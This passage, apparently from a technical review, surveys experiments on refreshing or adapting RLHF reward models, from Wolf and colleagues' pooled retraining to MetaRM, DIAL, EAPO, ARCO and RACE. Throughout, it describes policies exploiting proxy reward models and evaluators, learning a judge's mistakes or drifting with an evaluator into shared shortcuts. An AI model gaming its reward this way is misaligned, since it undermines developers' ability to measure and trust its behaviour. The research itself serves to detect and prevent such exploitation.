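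Wolf and colleagues looked beyond average scores by rescaling the proxy and gold scores to the same mean and variance and measuring how much the two distributions differed. In the runs with pooled data, the difference grew again at high KL distances in every round, and fastest in the first. Even a recently trained reward model seems to have become less reliable as the policy moved away from the answers that reward model was trained on.

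Wolf and colleagues describe the ideal endpoint of repeated refreshing as a reward model that would not change if the developer trained a policy against it and then retrained it on that policy's answers. Further refreshing would then be unnecessary. Theory guarantees steady convergence to such a point only under certain conditions, including that small changes in the reward model produce small changes in the policy's answers. PPO can turn a small change in the reward model into a large change in the policy, so the guarantee doesn't generally apply. As a rough test, a developer can still check how much retraining on fresh answers changes the reward model's scores. If they barely change, another refresh is unlikely to help much.

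### Combining reward models from several rounds

Training on pooled data takes longer with each round, so Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models they had already trained. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores did not significantly improve on using the newest model alone. Averaging the weights helped only at intermediate KL distances. Neither method worked as well as training on pooled data.

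The members of the earlier ensembles had all trained on the same comparisons. Here, each member had trained on answers from a different policy, and most were out of date. Suppose the first round's reward model overrates a certain kind of answer by 4 points and the next three do not. The mean of all four still overrates it by 1 point, so the policy can keep exploiting a mistake that the newest model no longer makes.

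The minimum score avoids this problem because a low score from one corrected model is enough to withhold the reward. With the 160-million-parameter models, both the mean and the minimum improved substantially and approached the results of pooling by the fourth round. Combining may be more worthwhile with larger reward models, but the two sizes tested are too small to show much about models with billions of parameters. Keeping every round's model in memory also increases the resources needed each time a response is scored, while pooling data affects only the resources needed to train the reward model.

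### Restarting or continuing the policy

Restarting from the SFT model gave the best results of the three starting points, although each restart throws away 6,000 steps of training. Anthropic and Meta also restarted their policies in the projects described earlier.

Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse. They overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. A policy trained on the same kind of data but restarted each time improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to falling entropy (less variety in the policy's answers), which left PPO with few alternatives to reinforce.

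Their compromise was to blend weights:

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous final policy

Setting η to 1 continues from the final policy. With η at 0.5, a weight that began one round at 0.2 and ended it at 0.6 would begin the next at 0.4. Blended policies improved steadily, particularly with the larger reward model, but did not match restarted ones within four rounds. Blending also could not recover the seeds that had overoptimized most severely.

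These results are evidence against continuing from a policy that has already collapsed, but they don't show that restarting is always better. Every policy trained for the full 6,000 steps with almost no KL penalty, and the researchers did not go back to a checkpoint from before the decline. The penalty also measured distance from the policy at the start of the current round, so a continuing policy could move further from the SFT model each round.

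### Updating after every 64 choices

Asghari and colleagues used much larger models, with a Gemma policy of about 9 billion parameters, and refreshed the reward model far more often. A simulator chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers plotted each policy's win rate against the baseline policy as the number of choices grew. They compared four schemes:

| Scheme | When training uses new choices | Answers sent for labelling |
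|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after collecting all of them | Baseline policy's |
| Periodic | From scratch after every 400 batches | Latest policy's |
| Online | After every batch of 64 | Current policy's |
| Information-directed | After every batch of 64 | Current policy's, in the pairs where 100 output heads disagree most |

If periodic batches also hold 64 choices, the periodic scheme would first retrain after 400 batches, or 25,600 choices. After 20,000 choices, it would not yet have retrained, while the online schemes would have updated both models more than 300 times.

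In an online update, the reward model first takes a training step on the 64 new choices, using the Bradley–Terry model. The policy then takes two steps using the updated reward model, the second on 64 new prompts that need no labels. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers. The highest-scoring answer is paired with the lowest, and the second-highest with the second-lowest. Each pair counts twice, once in each order, so that both answers receive an update.

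The core of the policy update for an answer Y, compared with an answer Y′, is

change in weights ∝ (s + ε) ∇ log π(Y|X)

Here X is the prompt, and ∇ log π(Y|X) is the direction in which changing the weights raises the probability of Y fastest. The signal s is positive if the reward model favours Y and negative if it favours Y′. Asghari and colleagues call the small positive constant ε an "affirmative nudge". They sum these changes over the batch and limit their total size before applying them.

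All the alternatives did much better than offline training with the same number of labels. The gain was especially large for the information-directed scheme, which needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match an offline policy trained on 200,000.

### The collapse and the nudge

Continuously updating the reward model did not keep training stable without the nudge, which changed how the policy learned from the scores. Asghari and colleagues report that "tanking," where performance improves for a while and then drops sharply, is common during RLHF. An out-of-date reward model probably doesn't explain this in the online scheme, where the reward model is never more than one batch behind.

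To see what the nudge does, suppose the signal s is the predicted chance that Y beats Y′, minus one half, and ε is 0.05.

| Predicted chance that Y wins | Signal without the nudge | Signal with the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.40 | +0.45 |
| 50% | 0 | +0.05 |
| 10% | −0.40 | −0.35 |

The nudge makes the push towards the better answer in a pair slightly stronger than the push away from the worse one. Without it, the two signals would cancel exactly.

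This small imbalance matters because an answer's log-probability can fall without limit. An answer with a probability of 10% can gain at most 2.3 in log-probability before it reaches 100%, but it loses 2.3 with every tenfold reduction. Some of the lost probability may go to text that the reward model has never scored. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes how negative examples can make a model fail catastrophically in this way. Dropping negative examples makes training stable, but it also keeps the policy close to the one that wrote the answers, which limits progress until the developer samples new ones. A scheme that samples new answers at every step is less limited.

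Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, tested training on accepted and rejected answers, separately and together. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy on four answers per prompt, treating the two with the highest reward as accepted and the other two as rejected. Training on accepted answers alone was stable at any strength of KL penalty they tried, but training on rejected answers alone needed a sufficiently strong penalty to be stable. Using both gave the fastest progress, but that policy was also the quickest to exploit the reward model.

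The nudge can also be seen as slight imitation. The update is the sum of s∇ log π(Y|X), the ordinary reinforcement term, and ε∇ log π(Y|X), which raises the probability of every answer used in training, good or bad. This second term makes the policy imitate its own recent answers. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) derives the same split for a related method that lowers the baseline, the reward level above which an answer's probability goes up.

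This term would average to zero if the answers were a random sample from the current policy, because a policy can't make all its answers more likely at once. It has a systematic effect when the answers come from an older policy or when training selects among them, as in the Google DeepMind scheme, which takes the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) finds that a shifted baseline keeps the policy from moving too far from the answers in its training data, which is similar to the purpose of a KL penalty. Both analyses concern related algorithms, so they make the explanation plausible but don't confirm it for these runs.

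### Tenfold measured, a thousandfold projected

Asghari and colleagues also expect their method to match, with 1 million labels, an offline policy trained on 1 billion. This 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. They fitted each scheme's win rate with the formula

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. A larger b means that the win rate approaches 100% faster as labels accumulate. They then read off how many offline labels would give the same win rate as a million information-directed ones.

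The projected gain depends heavily on the ratio between the two schemes' values of b. A gain of about 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million implies a ratio of about 2.2. With a ratio of 1.8 and the same gain at 20,000 labels, the projected gain at a million would be about 230. The formula also assumes that both win rates will keep rising towards 100%, but they could level off earlier. Testing the projection directly is not feasible because it would require a billion comparisons, about 700 times what Meta collected for Llama 2.

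The measured tenfold gain is much better supported, but it has limits too. The same simulator makes the choices and scores the final policies, so a policy that learns to exploit the simulator's weaknesses gets a higher win rate. Wolf and colleagues' gold model is also used for both. A scheme that learns a judge's preferences more efficiently could also learn its mistakes faster, and neither simulation's scores would show that as a failure. The copying in Ziegler and colleagues' online runs was a failure of this kind.

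A simulator also labels immediately and by stable standards. With people, each of the more than 300 updates would mean waiting for labels, and the supervision problems that led OpenAI to collect labels in batches would return. Asghari and colleagues do not publish all the details needed to repeat the experiment. Wolf and colleagues' study is easier to check because they used public models and data and listed their settings, but their models are so small that the results may not hold for larger ones.

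### Choosing which pairs to label

The information-directed scheme is the online scheme plus a rule for choosing which pair of answers to label. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, which can form 120 pairs. The reward model has 100 extra output heads, each of which estimates the chance that one answer in a pair beats the other. The scheme sends the simulator the pair whose estimates have the greatest variance. The table shows an example with three heads.

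| Pair | Heads' estimates that the first answer wins | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 50%, 10% | 50% | 0.107 |
| B | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 |
| C | 95%, 90%, 85% | 90% | 0.002 |

Averaged across the heads, pairs A and B both look close to even, but only pair A is worth labelling. The heads agree that pair B is close, so another label would teach the reward model very little. In one of the paper's examples, the policy classifies the sentiment of a comment. The pair with the least variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most is "positive" and "Neutral."

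Each head combines a small, fixed random network with a second network trained on the choices. Where there is enough data, the trained network can learn to cancel the random one, so the heads agree. Elsewhere, their random differences remain. The heads add less than 5% to the reward model's parameters, and training them doesn't change the large network beneath them.

Because the heads share that network, they can share its mistakes, as the members of a reward model ensemble do. But disagreement here determines only which pairs to label, so a misleading estimate wastes a label, whereas in an ensemble it can directly reward a bad answer. If all the heads confidently make the same mistake, they won't disagree, and the scheme is unlikely to select the comparison that would correct it. A developer could guard against this by choosing some pairs at random.

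*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) had already found that a similar approach greatly reduced the number of queries needed, though the policy stayed fixed while the reward model learned. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) introduces two new methods for selecting pairs and also reports strong results from fewer annotations across several tasks and training algorithms.

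In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, however, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that active selection barely improved win rates over random selection in online DPO, using policies with up to 7 billion parameters. It also made each cycle of labelling and updating take about 20 times as long. Its clearest benefit was in the least stable runs. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy was trained for harmlessness with a safety reward model as judge, average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points under random selection but held steady under active selection. The standard deviation across the random-selection runs was 15.9 points, so a few collapsed runs probably account for most of that fall.

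This is weaker evidence against the Google DeepMind scheme than the title suggests. Oh and colleagues tested only one method, which first picks the prompts where the policy's answers vary most, then the pairs whose answers differ most in the policy's implicit reward. Those may be pairs the policy can already rank with confidence, like pair C in the table. They also had no separate reward model to improve. They explain the null result by suggesting that answers from the current policy may already be so informative that a random sample is good enough, and that possibility is still relevant to any such scheme.

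### A fixed schedule or a warning sign

A third simulation concerns when to refresh the reward model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, writing a critique and a score for each answer it graded. The proxy was a generative reward model built from the same model as the policy.

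The benchmark was training directly on the expert's scores, which took around 100,000 graded answers and raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Training against a proxy that was never refreshed recovered 8% of that gain for stories and 39% for plans.

One method refreshed the proxy only when the expert's scores fell. Every 50 training steps, the expert graded 100 new answers. If the average score had fallen by at least a standard deviation, the researchers stopped training and rewrote the proxy's grading instructions using fresh critiques. For stories, this recovered up to 35% of the gain with about a fiftieth of the expert grades. Most of the improvement came before the second refresh, and for plans the method did no better than the unrefreshed proxy. The method used most of its expert grades to check for a decline and choose between candidate instructions.

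The other method fine-tuned the proxy on new critiques at fixed intervals and continued from the current policy. The table shows three schedules for the story task.

| Grades before training | Policy steps between refreshes | New grades at each refresh | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 9,000 | 500 | 4,500 | About 80% |
| 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | About 80% |

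Using a third as many grades made little difference between the last two schedules, though the schedule with the fewest grades made three times as many passes over its data. In the planning task, refreshing every 250 steps achieved the full gain with a tenth of the expert grades. Ye and Benton report that reasonable changes to the interval did not affect the results much.

These results don't show that updating the proxy on a fixed schedule is better than updating it in response to a warning sign, because the two methods also updated it in different ways. Fine-tuning changes the proxy far more than new instructions do. A developer could combine regular fine-tuning with occasional expert checks.

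The kind of reward model affected how long each refresh lasted. When Ye and Benton trained the proxy to predict only the expert's score, using as much data as in the first row of the table, each refresh made it agree with the expert again, but the policy overoptimized again within 200 steps. The proxy trained on full critiques lasted much longer. This supports Nvidia's expectation that generative reward models hold up better than single-score ones. It also means a refresh interval that suits one kind may be too long for the other.

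The researchers also tried choosing which answers the expert should critique for the grading instructions. They picked answers where the proxy's own repeated grades varied most, or where it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method produced a better proxy than random selection. With only 5 or 10 critiques in each prompt, two prompts written from the same critiques differed more than the selection methods did.

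Ye and Benton ran each method with only one or two seeds, and runs with identical data could begin to overoptimize at quite different points, so a retraining schedule based on one run could be too slow for the next. None of the three simulations varied only the number of refreshes while keeping the total labels and the training method fixed, so they don't establish the best interval between refreshes.

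### When a policy can safely continue

Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting the policy, while Asghari and colleagues' online schemes and Ye and Benton's fixed schedules succeeded by continuing to train the same one. The most likely reason for the difference is the amount of training between refreshes. Wolf and colleagues' policies took 6,000 PPO steps against one reward model, long enough to collapse, whereas the Google DeepMind policy took two steps for each batch of new choices. The nudge and the much larger reward model probably also helped.

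*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives one reason recovery can be so slow. It proves that a basic policy-gradient method can make the best answer exponentially unlikely even while average reward rises. The method then needs exponentially many steps to find that answer again. If a policy now writes a good kind of answer once in a million attempts, it would produce one about every thousand batches at 1,024 answers per batch, and even a perfect reward model could not reinforce it sooner. Restarting from the SFT model brings back the lost answers immediately. Meta similarly brought back Llama 2's rhymes by adding answers from earlier versions to its training data.

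Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy through three rounds of DPO, continuing from the latest weights each round. They saw no decline, and training took half as long as restarting. They kept the SFT model as the fixed reference, so the policy was still penalized for moving away from it. They also trained on the data from all previous rounds. Their reward model never changed, so the experiment supports continuing the policy but doesn't test refreshing the reward model.

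A developer who wants to save training time could therefore continue from the latest policy while measuring the KL penalty from the SFT model. It would be wise to save checkpoints often and have people, or a judge not used in training, compare them. If quality has fallen, the next round can start from a checkpoint saved before the decline. Wolf and colleagues did not test that option, but it would keep some earlier progress without relying on the new reward model to repair a collapsed policy.

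## Experiments on adapting the reward model without new human labels

Each refresh in those simulations required a judge to label the policy's new answers. Several groups have tried to avoid the wait for human labels by adapting the reward model using only what a developer already has: the old comparisons, the policy's unlabelled new answers, and tasks with checkable results.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

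Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the problem that a reward model is too simple to express human preferences exactly. Training therefore fits it best to the most common kinds of answers in the comparisons, which at first are the kinds the SFT model writes. Once the policy writes different answers, a different fit would be better, but even unlimited comparisons of the SFT model's answers would not produce it.

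Statisticians call this covariate shift under misspecification. The inputs change while the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same, and the model can't express that rule for all inputs. With enough data, a reward model that could express the rule exactly would not need the correction.

The earlier example about answer length shows the problem. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to about 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only multiply length by a single slope, a, in points per hundred words. In the old data, pairs like the first in the table below outnumber pairs like the second nine to one. The score gap is a for the first pair and −a for the second, so the loss is lowest when σ(a) equals the first pair's share of the data, 90%. That gives a = ln 9, or about 2.2, so the reward model favours longer answers at every length, even above 300 words.

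Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each pair's loss by

w = [π(chosen|x) × π(rejected|x)] / [π_SFT(chosen|x) × π_SFT(rejected|x)]

where π is the current policy. Pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write count for more. People's preference between two given answers doesn't depend on which model wrote them, so the old labels remain valid. Suppose policy training has halved the probability of each short answer and doubled that of each long one.

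| Pair | Preferred answer | Number in the data | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 words | 200 words | 9 | ½ × ½ = 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 400 and 500 words | 400 words | 1 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 |

The best slope is now ln(2.25/4), or about −0.6. The reward model therefore gives higher scores to shorter answers, which is correct for the policy's current answers but not for its earlier ones.

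Weights for real answers can become enormous because the ratios multiply across tokens. If every token in a pair of 100-token answers becomes 10% more likely, the pair's weight is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, and a few such pairs would dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error that grows in proportion to the largest weight. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so offsetting a tenfold increase in the largest weight takes about a hundred times as many pairs.

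They limit the weights in two ways. The first replaces the old probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% old and 10% new, which caps every weight at 10. The second, called flattening, raises each weight to a small power, which they set to 0.001.

Ideally, the reward model would be retrained after every policy update, but that would take far too much computing time. The practical method works in stages:

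1. Train an ordinary reward model and run PPO for 100,000 answers.
2. Calculate how likely the current policy is to write each answer in the old comparisons.
3. Retrain the reward model on the reweighted comparisons.
4. Reset the value function, measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the SFT model, and resume PPO.

### Did the weights cause the improvement?

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, which labelled about 278,000 pairs for each dataset. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the final policy's answer to a reference answer. The first row is an average over three seeds, and each of the other rows is from a single run.

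| Policy and task | Ordinary training | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, short chat answers | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, short chat answers | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The method also outperformed ordinary PPO when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, with a win rate of 70.4% compared with 57.0%. For the smallest policy, the retraining added only about 19% to the running time.

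These are large gains for a method that needs no new labels, but the weights probably explain little of them, because the reweighted data was nearly the same as the original data. With both limits in place, no pair can have a weight above 10^0.001, or 1.002. Even a pair whose two answers have together become 10⁴³ times less likely keeps about 91% of its weight. In the worked example, flattening alone would leave the slope at almost exactly 2.2.

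An ablation with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy supports the same conclusion. Ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Keeping the original reward model but moving the reference point for the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three, so moving the reference point accounts for most of the gain. The remaining one to four points come from single runs, and results in the main experiment varied by two or three points between seeds.

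Retraining could also have helped without any weights, because a new reward model makes somewhat different random mistakes from the one the policy has learned to exploit. The ablation didn't include a run that retrained on unweighted pairs, which would have tested this. Raising the flattening power from 0.001 to 0.03 makes the weights matter much more, but it produced no clear trend.

The evidence for reweighting itself comes from a toy problem. The policy chose points on a plane, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units, far too simple to fit the true reward everywhere. With the raw weights, the method came close to the best possible policy in three stages, while ordinary PPO stopped improving early. This confirms the covariate-shift argument, but it doesn't show whether the weights can be kept stable and still be useful for answers of realistic length.

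Reweighting also needs old comparisons that resemble the new answers. If no one compared 600-word answers, there is nothing to reweight, even though the formula is still defined because a language model gives every possible answer some probability. The developer must also know how likely the original policy was to write each answer. That rules out much of the data used for a model such as Llama 2, whose reward models were trained partly on text from public websites.

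### Separating the policy's new answers

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, use the new answers themselves. They scored pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts at different points in PPO and found that the score gaps became less varied as training went on. They took this as a sign that the reward model was losing its ability to tell the policy's answers apart. Their method, which Wang and colleagues had outlined in their work on preference strength, retrains the reward model in repeated steps:

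1. Score several new answers to each prompt and measure how far apart the scores are.
2. Make a temporary copy of the reward model and change it slightly to spread those scores further.
3. Calculate the temporary copy's pairwise loss on a batch of old comparisons.
4. Use the gradient of that loss to update the original reward model, and discard the copy.

To a first approximation, this adds a term to the old loss that favours changes which both fit the old labels and spread the new scores. The measure of spread is

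J = (2/k²) × the sum of σ(|r_i − r_j|) over all pairs of answers

where k is the number of answers and r_i is the score of answer i. The absolute value means that J takes no account of which answer scores higher. If a 300-word answer scores 5 and a 600-word one scores 1, J is the same as if the scores were reversed. Only the old labels determine the order.

MetaRM therefore assumes that the same features separate good answers from bad in both the old data and the new answers. If the reward model learned from the old comparisons that longer is better, the easiest way to spread the new scores may be to widen the 600-word answer's lead. The method also assumes that similar scores are a fault. But as Meta's annotators found with Llama 2, a better policy produces more near-ties, and a reward model that spreads their scores apart adds noise.

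Dou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policies for several rounds, adapting the reward model each time. People compared the policies' answers with the SFT model's on 100 prompts per task. The table shows wins and losses and omits ties.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48–20 | 44–17 | 54–30 |
| 2 | 63–9 | 65–8 | 57–31 |
| 3 | 72–6 | 69–2 | 63–22 |
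| 4 | 68–5 | 65–12 | 77–16 |
| 5 | – | – | 69–19 |

Wins fell in the last round of every task. Each drop is small enough to be due to chance, but GPT-4's evaluations also showed fewer wins at the same points. In the dialogue tasks, the reward kept rising in the fourth round, so the adapted reward model's scores did not show that progress had stopped. The researchers still needed evaluations from people or GPT-4 to decide when to stop.

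The best round also beat ordinary PPO by 67 wins to 5 on helpfulness and 54 to 27 on summaries. But these comparisons don't include a policy trained for the same number of rounds with an ordinary reward model, so some of the advantage may come from more training.

### Matching features across old and new answers

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, try to make the reward model's internal features similar for old and new answers, so that a scoring rule learned on the old answers also works on the new ones. Their method, DIAL, adds a second output head, called a critic, that learns to tell the two sets of answers apart. The underlying network learns to make that difficult, while the scoring head continues to learn from the old labels.

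The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Wu and Choudhury prove that the error on new answers is at most the error on old answers plus a multiple of this distance. The multiple depends on how sharply the scores can change.

One experiment tested DIAL during PPO on prompts that a model should either answer or refuse. After each pass of policy training, DIAL adapted the reward model to the policy's latest answers without labels for them. On average over three seeds, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a fixed reward model. This task suits DIAL because refusals remain easy to recognize however much the policy's wording changes.

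Their other experiments transferred preferences between different kinds of text. With ten labelled safety comparisons and 130,000 unlabelled examples, average accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0%. The method worked much less well when the two kinds of text differed greatly. A reward model trained on short fragments of student arguments had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human scores for full essays. DIAL raised this to 0.56, while training on labelled essays gave 0.86. There may be a similar problem when a policy's answers have moved far from the labelled ones.

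Matching features can also align the wrong things. Wu and Choudhury give the example of picking the odd one out, where the labelled data has a vegetable among fruits and the new data has a fruit among vegetables. The network could make fruits and vegetables look the same to the critic and still learn the rule "not fruit", which is wrong on the new data.

Policy training creates another difficulty because it is meant to change the mix of good and bad answers. Suppose half the old answers were good and 90% of the new ones are. If the features separate good answers from bad ones and have exactly the same distribution for old and new answers, half the new answers must have features like those of bad old answers. Only 10% of the new answers are bad, so at least 40% must be good answers that the reward model will score too low.

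### Evaluators anchored by checkable answers

More recent projects update the evaluator and the policy together and use correct answers to keep the evaluator accurate. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (EAPO; Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to questions about very long documents. The policy quotes the passages it will rely on, then reasons from them and answers. The evaluator rates the quoted evidence from 1 to 5. The reward weights a correct answer at 0.6, the evidence rating at 0.3 and the required format at 0.1.

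Every 20 steps, the researchers fine-tune the evaluator on some of its own recent judgments. They keep only high ratings that went with correct answers and low ratings that went with wrong ones. Reference answers provide the outside check on correctness, though a language model decides whether the policy's answer matches them.

For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model, the average score on eight benchmarks rose from 58.0% to 59.2% when training rewarded only correct answers, and to 63.1% with EAPO. Performance levelled off after about step 50 with a frozen evaluator but kept rising with an updated one. This comparison is one of the few direct tests of updating an evaluator without human labels.

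Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, train agents that answer questions through a series of searches. A rubric model writes three criteria for each action, such as whether a search targets the right person, and scores the action against them. It then learns from the final result by minimizing

(sum of the step scores − R)²

where R is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. If three steps score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss is 0.16 after a correct answer and 0.36 after a wrong one. Reference answers are the anchor here too, but they constrain only the total. Giving all the credit to the first search fits a correct answer as well as giving it all to the last.

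A KL penalty keeps the wording of the rubric model's criteria close to that of a frozen earlier version of the model. Without it, the model could write meaningless criteria that happened to produce convenient scores.

ARCO had the highest exact-match accuracy in all six combinations of dataset and model, beating the best alternative by 0.8 to 2.8 points. Each test had only 500 questions, so each difference could be due to chance. The main ablations change the rubric model's output or input but never freeze the model, so they don't show how much updating it contributes.

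The Chinese company Moonshot AI describes a broader use of the same idea in its report on the language model Kimi K2 (2025). The model acts as its own critic for open-ended tasks, comparing pairs of its answers using written criteria. During training, Moonshot keeps updating the critic on the policy's answers to tasks with checkable results, using the outcomes of those checks as the training signal. The company expects the improved judgment to carry over to tasks such as creative writing. The report does not compare the updated critic with a frozen one.

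### Updating a rubric without outside labels

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACE, a method that uses no reference answers. One 8-billion-parameter model alternates between answering prompts and writing the rubric for judging the answers. A separate 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose weights stay fixed, applies the rubric.

RACE switches to training the rubric writer when too many groups of answers receive almost identical high scores. It uses stored cases in which the answers varied but their scores barely did. In each case, it rewards a new rubric for widening the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers without reversing their order. Suppose the old rubric gave scores of 0.80 and 0.78. A new rubric that puts the first answer ahead by 0.05 receives the maximum reward of 1, while one that puts it behind by 0.05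 receives −1.

RACE therefore relies only on the frozen judge and its earlier ordering to rank the two answers, and that ordering may rest on a score difference of 0.02. If the two scores were equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule chose the order, and the rubric writer still learns to reproduce it. Like MetaRM, RACE rewards separating the answers' scores without any new information about which answer is better.

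It still did well on tests with known answers, averaging 73.0 across eight benchmarks of maths, code, reasoning and knowledge. The average was 70.1 when the original 8-billion-parameter model wrote fixed rubrics, and 71.3 for a method that switched between the two roles every 50 steps. These benchmarks don't measure the quality of open-ended answers, where rubrics are most needed.

### When evaluator and policy drift together

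The main objection to all these methods is that an evaluator and a policy trained on each other's outputs can converge on the same shortcut. The policy learns to produce a feature that the evaluator scores highly, the feature becomes common, and the evaluator then trains on data full of it. Scores stay high even though the outputs may not have improved.

EAPO's filter could reinforce an evaluator's mistake. Suppose the evaluator wrongly gives high ratings to any long quotation, and 80% of answers with long quotations are correct for other reasons. Out of 100 such judgments, the filter keeps the 80 with correct answers and discards the 20 with wrong ones, which are the evidence against the mistake. In the remaining data, a long quotation always goes with a high rating and a correct answer, so fine-tuning strengthens the mistake. ARCO's loss keeps the failures, which would pull the total score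 for such attempts down towards 0.8.

In EAPO, a correct answer in the right format earns at least 0.7, while a wrong answer with perfect evidence earns at most 0.4. But the policy trains with GRPO, which compares answers to the same question. When all of those answers are correct and properly formatted, only their evidence ratings differ, so the evaluator alone determines which ones are reinforced.

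Giving the evaluator more influence eventually hurt performance. When Guan and colleagues raised the weight on evidence from 0.3 to 0.5 and lowered the weight on correct answers to match, the average score fell from 63.1% to 59.2%, no better than with no evidence reward. They suggest that the evidence reward distracted the policy from the final answer, but the fall would also make sense if the policy had learned to exploit the evaluator.

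Their other measurements are more reassuring. They asked the evaluator to pick the best of six sets of quotations and compared its choices with passages selected by a stronger model that had access to the correct answer. The evaluator's accuracy rose from 69% to 74% over 60 steps, the opposite of what joint drift would produce. They also ran a blind check of 100 questions that both the EAPO policy and a policy trained on correct answers alone had answered correctly. Three annotators found that the quoted evidence fully supported the answer 97.3% of the time with EAPO and 92.6% with the other policy. The check didn't include the frozen evaluator, so it can't show whether updating made the evidence better or worse.

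The most relevant test of RACE replaced the small judge with GPT-5.4. RACE's rubrics still distinguished good answers from bad better than the 50-step method's, scoring 65.7 to 63.4 on RewardBench 2 and 62.2 to 57.9 on JudgeBench, another benchmark for judges. The rubric writer had therefore learned more than the quirks of the judge it trained with.

A different design gives the policy less incentive to deceive the evaluator. In *CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a search agent can ask a critic for advice partway through a task, but the agent's reward depends on whether its attempts end in a correct answer, not on a score from the critic. The critic learns from pairs of attempts that were similar until the advice, after which one succeeded and the other failed. Results eventually stopped improving when only the agent or only the critic was trained, but kept improving when training alternated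 between them. This supports updating each as the other changes, at least when the reward depends on correct answers.

The problem is harder for Kimi K2's critic because it also judges work that has no correct answer. If the critic came to favor flattery or ornate prose, updates from checkable tasks would do little to correct it, because that preference would rarely affect whether a program passes its tests. A developer could check for such drift by keeping a frozen copy of the original critic and having people compare answers on which the two versions disagree. This takes far fewer human labels than a full refresh, but it would miss any preference that both versions share.

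## Studies of accuracy and the policy that results

Several groups have trained policies against many reward models and compared the results. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but there were enough exceptions that accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing between good candidates. Meta's researchers had earlier expected that, everything else being equal, any improvement in Llama 2's reward model would carry over directly to Llama 2. Developers who simply pick the most accurate reward model available make the same assumption. But everything else may not be equal, and in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, a mismatch between the reward model's family and the policy's outweighed a lead in accuracy.

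### Ten reward models with different shares of wrong labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each one. They used each in turn as the gold reward model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They then optimized the same Llama 3 model against every reward model, using best-of-n sampling with up to 1,280 answers and PPO with no KL penalty.

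A proxy's accuracy was its rate of agreement with the gold model on pairs of answers from RewardBench. To measure the result, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement each proxy delivered:

share of gain = [J(π) − J(π₀)] / [J(π*) − J(π₀)]

J is the average gold score, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimized against the proxy, and π* is a policy optimized in the same way against the gold model. If π₀ scores 1.0, π scores 2.2 and π* scores 3.0, optimizing against the proxy achieved 60% of the gain from optimizing against the gold model.

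The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.66 for best-of-n sampling and 0.47 for PPO. It is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the more accurate of two proxies gave the better result about 83% of the time in best-of-n sampling and 73% in PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak and emphasize that proxies of similar accuracy often led to quite different policies.

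These correlations are imprecise. In a later test of KL penalties with the same reward models, the rank correlation for PPO without a penalty was 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the earlier test. It rose to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, perhaps because the policy stayed closer to the answers used to measure accuracy. But with that penalty, the most accurate proxy was less likely to produce the best policy.

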